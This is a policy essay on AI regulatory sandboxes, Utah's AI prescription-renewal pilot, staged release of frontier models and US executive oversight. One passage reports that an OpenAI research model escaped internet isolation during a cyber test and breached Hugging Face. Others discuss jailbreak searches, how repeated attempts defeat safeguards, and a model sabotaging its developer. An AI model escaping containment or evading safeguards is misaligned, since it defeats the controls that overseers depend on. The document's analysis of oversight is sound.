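The 2026 amendments widened real-world testing in two ways. Article 60 now also covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys, though developers must still follow any separate rules on testing those products. A new Article 60a, which Holistic AI's *Article 60a* reproduces in full, covers AI in cars, trains, aircraft and machinery. It lets each country decide whether to allow tests. A country that allows them must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission before the framework takes effect.

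Article 60a repeats some of the conditions of Article 60 but not all of them.

| Condition | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to the plan | Approval by the authority, or silence for 30 days where national law allows | The developer and the authority must agree on it |
| Registration in the EU database | Required for most tests | Not required |
| Six months, with one extension | Yes | Yes |
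| Consent of subjects | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs that people can reverse or disregard | Required | Not required |

Dropping the last condition is understandable, since nobody can undo a car's braking after the fact. But it also removes a safeguard where mistakes can kill, so it makes sense that Article 60a requires actual agreement on the plan. Consent is hard to apply to these tests because a passenger in an experimental car can agree to the risk, but the pedestrians around it, like the woman whom the Cruise car dragged in San Francisco, cannot all be asked. Countries must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and how well they protect people on the street will depend on the frameworks they write.

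It is unclear how Article 60a interacts with existing vehicle and aviation rules. Tests must comply with those rules, but the rules may not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing." A developer could argue that this lets a test go ahead even if an existing rule would block it. If courts agreed, Article 60a would relax the law more than any sandbox provision does.

### Emergency permission

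Article 46 is the closest thing in the Act to a conditional drug approval. According to RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, an authority can let a specific high-risk system onto its national market before the conformity assessment is finished if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, the environment or key infrastructure. During severe floods, for example, it might permit a system that sorts emergency calls by urgency.

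Before granting permission, the authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As in adaptive licensing, the authority may be less certain of this than it would normally have to be. The permission is temporary, and the developer must complete the assessment "without undue delay," but the Act sets no maximum length. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, who have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. For products such as medical devices, only the emergency exceptions in their own laws apply.

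In urgent cases, the police and civil protection agencies can start using a system without permission, as long as they request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. Discarding an output cannot undo an arrest based on it or the dispatch of an ambulance to the wrong address, so the only protection against those harms is the agency's own judgment before it uses the system.

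### Whether silence should count as approval

The best argument for tacit approval is that, without it, an understaffed authority could block harmless tests just by not answering. There is also a precedent in the United States, where a company can generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after submitting its plans, unless the FDA objects. Even with tacit approval, the AI developer still has to write a plan, obtain consent and limit how long the test lasts, and the authority can step in later.

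Drug trials are an imperfect precedent because an ethics committee must also approve them before they begin. Article 60 preserves any ethical review that other laws require but adds none. A company testing a hiring tool with an employer might therefore start before anyone outside the two businesses has examined the risks.

Whether silence counts as approval or refusal matters less when the authority reviews more plans on time. Suppose it reviews half of them within 30 days, rejects 90% of the unsafe plans it reviews and never rejects a safe one. If silence counts as approval, all safe tests go ahead, but so do 55% of unsafe ones. If silence counts as refusal, only 5% of unsafe tests go ahead, but half of the safe ones have to wait. If the authority reviewed 95% of plans on time, tacit approval would let through about 15% of unsafe tests, and refusal by default would delay only 5% of safe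 ones.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because many countries were late in setting up their authorities. Tacit approval is therefore most likely to take effect where oversight is weakest. It also conflicts with affirmative safety, because the developer has to present a case but nobody has to be persuaded by it.

The law could keep most of the benefit of tacit approval by limiting it to tests in which the system's output cannot influence a decision about anyone, such as a hiring tool whose rankings recruiters never see. A test that affects people's jobs, benefits or schooling would need an official's explicit approval, and so would an extension. National lawmakers can already require an explicit decision before a test starts, because tacit approval applies only where national law provides for it.

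## AI sandboxes in the United States and the United Kingdom

Utah can negotiate an agreement with an AI company not to enforce particular rules against it for a limited time. The best-documented agreement lets software renew prescriptions, which state law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The EU's sandboxes, by contrast, waive fines but leave nearly all the rules in place.

### Which rules Utah relaxed

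Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office argues that many rules predate AI and can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm lawmakers had in mind. It can relax a rule only through an agreement that the industry's regulator also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. Each year the office reports its findings to the legislature and recommends changes in the law. Its first agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

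The prescription agreement is with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, and the parties signed it in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription within the agreed limits. It also promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI and whose only role is to be the named prescriber. That second promise is hard to reconcile with the office's current public statement that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched."

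Patients keep their right to sue. In May 2026, however, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure against it or self-insure. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is still unclear whether a court would hold the company responsible as it would a prescribing doctor.

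Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal rules also technically bar AI from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA choosing not to act.

### From full review to sampling

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

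Doctors' checks become lighter over three stages. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, announced a similarly structured Utah pilot in which AI does a harder task, writing initial prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the pilot's terms.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | A doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy | Two doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients |
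| Stage 2 | A doctor reviews every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, for up to 500 patients |
| Stage 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review 10% each month, and every escalation or side effect |
| Target for advancing | Benchmarks with no numbers in the signed agreement | 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events |

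Nolla's exit criterion of 95% agreement between doctors and the AI in 100 cases is demanding. If the true agreement rate were 90%, the AI would have only about a 6% chance of meeting it. The target of no serious harm is easier to meet by luck. Even if the treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients.

The office has tightened Doctronic's first stage. Originally the AI could advance after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so it might have begun renewing blood thinners unsupervised after handling mostly blood pressure pills. Now each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the next stage. The review rate in the second stage is less certain. The signed agreement requires doctors to review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription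 refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August that Doctronic would check only 10%.

### The first five months

Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026, seven months after launch. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

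The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because second doctors reviewed only the disagreements, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. If Doctronic faced a target like Nolla's 95%, it would fail on the first doctor's judgment but pass on the combined one. The office's own comparison is more useful. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

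Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case, using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not have known that anything was missing. Agreement between the doctors and the AI is also only an indirect measure of patients' health. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

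If the rates in these results continued into the third stage, about 30 of every 1,000 renewals approved by the AI would be unacceptable to both doctors on the information available. Reviewing 5–10% of all approved renewals would catch between one and three of those 30, after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy. Many of the others would do no harm, since a doctor who wants a newer lab result may still end up renewing the drug.

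The AI also erred toward caution. Doctors considered 31% of its referrals to them unnecessary. The office welcomed this caution in a new system and saw no urgent need to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, found potential vulnerabilities. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page concludes that the safeguards substantially limit harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. These conclusions give less assurance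 about people who deliberately deceive the AI, for example to obtain a drug that is dangerous for them.

Doctronic reports to the office every month on approvals, denials, agreement rates and complaints. It must also report any bad health outcome that it learns resulted from a renewal. But if a patient collapses two months after a renewal, the patient and the hospital may never connect the two. The office has since begun an independent evaluation.

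### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor still approved every renewal. This was a good answer about the first stage, but the pilot is meant to reach stages where no doctor approves a renewal beforehand. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the office has asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals.

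The state relies heavily on its list of permitted drugs. The list has about 190 entries and leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the office, drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The office used these exclusions to argue that Doctronic need not see a patient's full medical record. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. Requiring one or the other could shut out some of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider and who may have the most to gain.

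However, the same memo undermines the claim that the listed drugs need little monitoring. It says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring lab results for three blood thinners and a diuretic. The office later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, from the list.

Supporters can fairly reply that ordinary renewals are often cursory. Covering doctors approve many from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office concedes that this isn't a complete defense, because a pharmacist talks to the patient and may know their history. Another risk is that a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received, which Mello calls "scope creep" in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription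 Renewals* (2026). Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that its system is safe.

### Texas

A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 created a sandbox that allows longer tests. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without a license that state law would otherwise require. It must first assess the system's likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and submit a plan for dealing with harm. It then reports quarterly rather than monthly. The state cannot waive the law's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to incite self-harm or crime. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that authority over clinical AI is also unsettled in Texas, so a dispute like the one between Utah's AI office and medical board could arise there.

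### The UK's AI Airlock and AI Growth Lab

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox, the AI Airlock, to work out how to assess medical AI. Taking part does not allow a company to sell its product. The first phase, which ended in 2025, covered problems such as detecting false statements by a chatbot that answers questions about clinical guidelines, explaining a model's predictions to doctors, and monitoring AI after hospitals adopt it. The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026).

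On November 23, 2026, the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, opened applications for a mental health version of the Airlock. They want to learn what evidence to require for products such as therapy chatbots. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Only some of these chatbots have a medical purpose that makes them subject to medical device rules, so even a good assessment method would not cover them all. NICE will test its methods separately from its live evaluations, so a failed experiment need not affect a real decision.

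In October 2025, the UK government proposed a program closer to Utah's, the AI Growth Lab, which would let officials temporarily modify rules in many sectors for supervised trials of AI. The government asked for comments until January 2026 on whether a central body or the existing regulators should run it. It also suggested barring trials from changing some protections, including consumer and workers' rights. Modifying rules set by statute would require Parliament to grant new powers.

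### The federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in the U.S. Senate on September 10, 2025. The bill would create a waiver program in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

To apply, a company would need to have a US business or promise to establish one within 180 days of signing an agreement, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. The director of the science office could also propose a waiver, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*.

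Senator Ted Cruz's proposed program would let companies seek relief from any federal agency's rules that apply to their AI product, service or development method, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. A draft of the bill covers "enforcement, licensing, or authorization requirements" and lets companies provide products to consumers "on a limited basis" (Nextgov/FCW, *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox*, 2025). Reviewers would consider risks, including those to health and safety.

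A waiver would last two years, and four renewals could extend it to ten years. The program would end after 12 years unless Congress renewed it.

The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to respond, plus one 30-day extension. If it did not answer in that time, the science office would presume that it had no objection. Silence has a similar effect in some EU countries when a developer wants to test a high-risk system, but an EU test can last a year at most.

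Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the bill, says the director of the science office could override an agency's refusal.

Cruz argues that the bill would let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability" and help lawmakers keep rules up to date. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah's earlier sandboxes and financial sandboxes in more than 50 countries. The committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* reports that the chip designer Arm supports the bill for bringing clarity and predictability. Companies do need a way around rules that make no sense for AI, and publishing a waiver is better than quietly not enforcing a rule.

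But Utah is a poor precedent for the bill's most important provisions. Its AI office cannot act without the relevant regulator's signature, whereas the federal office could proceed if an agency did not respond, or even if it refused. Financial sandboxes are also poor precedents, at least in the UK, where the FCA decides whether to waive its own rules.

Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner object in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (Center for American Progress, September 2026) that the bill would create an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." The length of the waivers supports their objection. Two years may be enough to test a product, but after ten years a company has just been operating under different rules from its competitors. If a rule is wrong, the agency can change it for everyone after hearing from the public.

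The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it, and Legilist's *SANDBOX Act* page showed no further action as of May 2026.

### What a company must show first

| Program | Before a protection is lifted | How officials learn of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Safety plan that the office and the regulator accept, then approval to leave the first stage | Monthly company reports, complaints and audits |
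| Texas | Assessment of likely effects and a plan for dealing with harm | Quarterly company reports |
| AI Airlock | Does not apply, because participation permits no sales | Studies how to assess risks |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Application that addresses the risks, which an agency's silence can help through | Mainly company reports |

Utah comes closest to affirmative safety, because a company has to produce evidence before doctors stop approving each prescription. But none of the programs requires a comparison between people who use the AI and similar people who don't, which is needed to measure harm. If 1% of patients who renew a prescription in the usual way had a serious problem with their medication within three months, and AI renewals raised this to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doctronic's first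 two stages, as originally planned, covered 1,250 patients in total. Utah could still make the comparison later by matching insurance records across the state, if it kept the pilot small enough to reverse until the results came in.

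## Staged release of frontier AI models in practice

Doctronic's software cannot leave its first stage until Utah's AI office agrees. Frontier models face no equivalent federal requirement, and their developers have mostly decided who gets a new model first and when everyone else gets it. In 2026 the White House began to take part in those decisions, while maintaining that developers did not need its permission.

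### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

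Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers to learn how convincing the models' text was and how well software could detect it. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it had not announced beforehand what results would justify or prevent the next release, and it judged the evidence itself. Delay also became less useful after two recent computer science graduates published their own recreation of the full model in August. And because every version was open-weight, OpenAI could not recall a model after releasing it.

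### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Selected organizations could use it through a program called Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), these organizations included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code, and were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

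Anthropic intended the restriction to give defenders a head start. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

By June 2, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). After working with these partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, Anthropic opened the program to about 150 more organizations. The count shows that defenders found the model useful, but not how many of the flaws they would have found with older tools. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities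 overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

A flaw also remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If maintainers fixed 5% of the remaining flaws each week, they would have fixed about 37% after nine weeks and 74% after six months. The share of serious flaws fixed would therefore have been a better exit criterion than the number found, and outsiders could have checked it.

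Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but its "eventual goal," as quoted by the AI vendor WaveSpeed, was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale." The safety of a deployment depends mainly on whether safeguards stop attackers. Anthropic could learn little about that from Glasswing because it had picked partners who were unlikely to attack anyone.

### Fable 5 and trusted access

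On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5's counterpart, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of vetted partners, though Anthropic aimed to open it more broadly later, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend both models, then allowed them to return over the following weeks.

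mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, which has been open to anyone since September 1, refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. Anthropic can therefore limit what the public does with the model without limiting who can use it, which is otherwise hard with a general-purpose model.

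The arrangement relies on the safeguards recognizing dangerous requests. If they stop 99% of them and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Developers can lower that chance by watching for repeated attempts and closing the account, which they can do only because they host the model.

OpenAI has similar programs, usually called trusted access. In May 2026 it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams. Rowe, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview*, lists Bank of America, BlackRock, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the participants. OpenAI now runs Daybreak for cyber defense and Rosalind for the life sciences. Security teams have a good argument for such programs. They often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a public model may refuse to help because it cannot distinguish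 them from criminals.

Vetting an organization is weaker protection than it may appear, because its individual employees are the ones who use the model. If 200 organizations each gave 50 employees access, and each employee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model or having their login stolen, the chance of at least one such case would be about 63%. Developers therefore still have to monitor vetted users, even after relaxing the safeguards for them.

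### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The table follows *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

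| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Whether it tries to get around restrictions, how it behaves in replays of past coding work, and how easily people can monitor it |
| Staff use | Employees use it for real work | Training in safe behavior, misuse filters, monitoring | Further safety tests, automated attacks on its safeguards, and alerts from staff use, plus outside testing for the most capable models |
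| Public release | Individuals and organizations use it | The same training and filters, plus investigation of suspicious accounts | Does not apply |

Staff use provides evidence that isolated tests cannot, because employees give the model real tasks over long periods. It also creates a new hazard, because the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI itself regards this as a large change in risk. It has no measure of how much the hazard grows between research and staff use, whereas reactor operators know roughly how much it grows when they raise a reactor from 1% to 5% of full power. A model trying to sabotage its developer might have more opportunity during staff use than after public release.

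Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. So the executives who gain from an early release also decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. There is some reason to worry about this, because the New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

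OpenAI can also change the criteria. Its framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires safeguards during development as well as at release. In August, as its Astra model approached that level, OpenAI began rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1 the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools, could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI could still release Astra, but only with stronger safeguards.

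Rewriting rules after a serious failure is sensible, and some of OpenAI's changes have been demanding. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. In September it proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The ideal is a full safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star." On November 16 it announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Outside assessors make it harder for leadership to overlook bad evidence, but a regulator could also refuse the release.

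### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, that gave the government a role before AI models are released. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to create both a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers within 60 days.

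The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development meets that definition
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

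The 30 days come before the partners' access, not before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' period and no result that would end it. It also gives no criteria for choosing the partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that developers can do little to challenge the NSA's decision, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. The definition depends only on cyber capability, so it would exclude a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

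The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but this provision does not ban them. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models that same month. A developer that declined to join the voluntary framework therefore could not be sure that the government would not restrict its model.

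### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was the first to release a major model under these conditions, before the agencies had written the framework. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

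On June 24, chief executive Sam Altman told staff about the limited release, according to The Information, and discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not one this strict. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI did not name the partners, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

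OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence that the model was safe enough. First, it tested the capabilities of the strongest version, Sol, which found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical level, while acknowledging that such thresholds cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools. Second, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. Third, outside experts attacked the safeguards.

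OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether legitimate users could still work normally when safeguards paused or blocked some of their requests. Twenty trusted companies could test that reasonably well, but like the Glasswing partners, they were a poor sample of attackers. Evidence that the safeguards would hold therefore had to come from the deliberate attacks and the government's own tests.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran those tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and that night the company set the public launch for July 9. The preview had lasted less than two weeks.

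There is a strong case for calling this de facto licensing. Officials asked for the limit and approved the customers, and OpenAI waited for the tests to finish before it widened access. OpenAI complied but objected that the process kept its best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners." The government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models.

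The White House rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The official pointed to the order's clause on licensing and described the tests and meetings as voluntary. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since the company says it cooperated because it thought doing so was the fastest route to a broad release.

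The official may be right about the law, but how free OpenAI was in practice depends on what would have happened if it had refused, which nobody has tested. If the process was in effect a license, it lacked the usual protections. A company that applies for drug approval or a reactor license knows the legal standard and can challenge a refusal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and the public could not see why officials were satisfied.

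It also fell short of affirmative safety. According to OpenAI, the government supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, so release was the default and testers had to find a reason to stop it.

A check before release also misses models that a company never plans to release. On July 5, two days before the reported green light, OpenAI began responding to the incident that included the Hugging Face breach. The model mainly responsible was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not intend to release. The order ties the timing of government access to a planned release, so the government might never test a research model like this.

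### The unpublished August framework

The agencies' deadline was August 1 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). On August 3 an official said that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the text on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

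Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had read the review framework's rules but open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the rules. A developer that knows the rules can prepare its evidence and schedule its launch around them, which competitors that have not seen them cannot do.

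Leaving out open-source developers is a particular problem because early review matters most for models that cannot be withdrawn after release. Thirty days of government access could be the last chance to find a danger before anyone can download the weights. Selecting trusted partners makes little sense for an open-weight model unless the developer offers it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it covers open-weight models.

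The government has good reasons to keep part of the process secret. Publishing detailed cyber tests could show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to pass. But the government could publish the deadlines, the kinds of evidence it wants, the rules for choosing partners and a way to appeal without revealing the tests. Drone waiver approvals sped up once the Federal Aviation Administration told applicants which precautions it would accept.

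The White House's later public steps have dealt with companies' own controls rather than the release of particular models. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, bring in independent auditors, and have a board-level committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

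The companies met administration officials again on December 3. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. An auditor could tell the public whether a company follows its own release rules, but under this arrangement the companies still decide how much evidence those rules should require.

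## Proposals for conditional and staged authorization of frontier models

Several published proposals would put the criteria for releasing a frontier model into US law. These criteria are now left to developers or kept secret. Of the four main proposals, only *Certified Safe*, the 2024 scheme based on aircraft certification, would require developers to get permission before release. None sets a schedule for opening a finished model to more people in stages, as California did with driverless taxis.

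### Certification modeled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* would apply to any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer would report the planned amount while still designing the model. For most projects of this size, a board of independent experts and officials from a new federal agency would decide whether the model can pass each gate.

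Before training, the developer describes the model, its data, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. It also predicts how well the model will perform at several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions). The required protection depends on these predictions. A developer that overestimates the model's capability pays for protection it doesn't need, and one that underestimates it risks a pause. For example, the board could halt the run if a model already matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and was still improving fast.

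During training, the two sides write a "certification basis," a list of every requirement the model must meet before deployment, and plan experiments for each one. Aviation requirements are very specific. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The Federal Aviation Administration also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Similarly, if checkpoints showed that an AI model was learning to use the internet by itself, the agency might also require it to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

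After training, the developer runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence. The developer can also modify the model and redo many of the tests, or seek approval to deploy it in a narrower setting where the requirement doesn't apply. A successful model gets a card listing the conditions under which the developer may deploy it, and any other deployment is illegal. The agency can later suspend or revoke the certificate.

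This is staged authorization across a model's development, but the final decision is yes or no for each setting. The scheme does not require a small release to supply evidence for a larger one. The certificates need no regular renewal, because *Certified Safe* assumes that the frontier will advance quickly. This is a weakness, since an older model can stay in use long after people find new ways to misuse it. The scheme relies on repeated testing and inspections to catch such problems.

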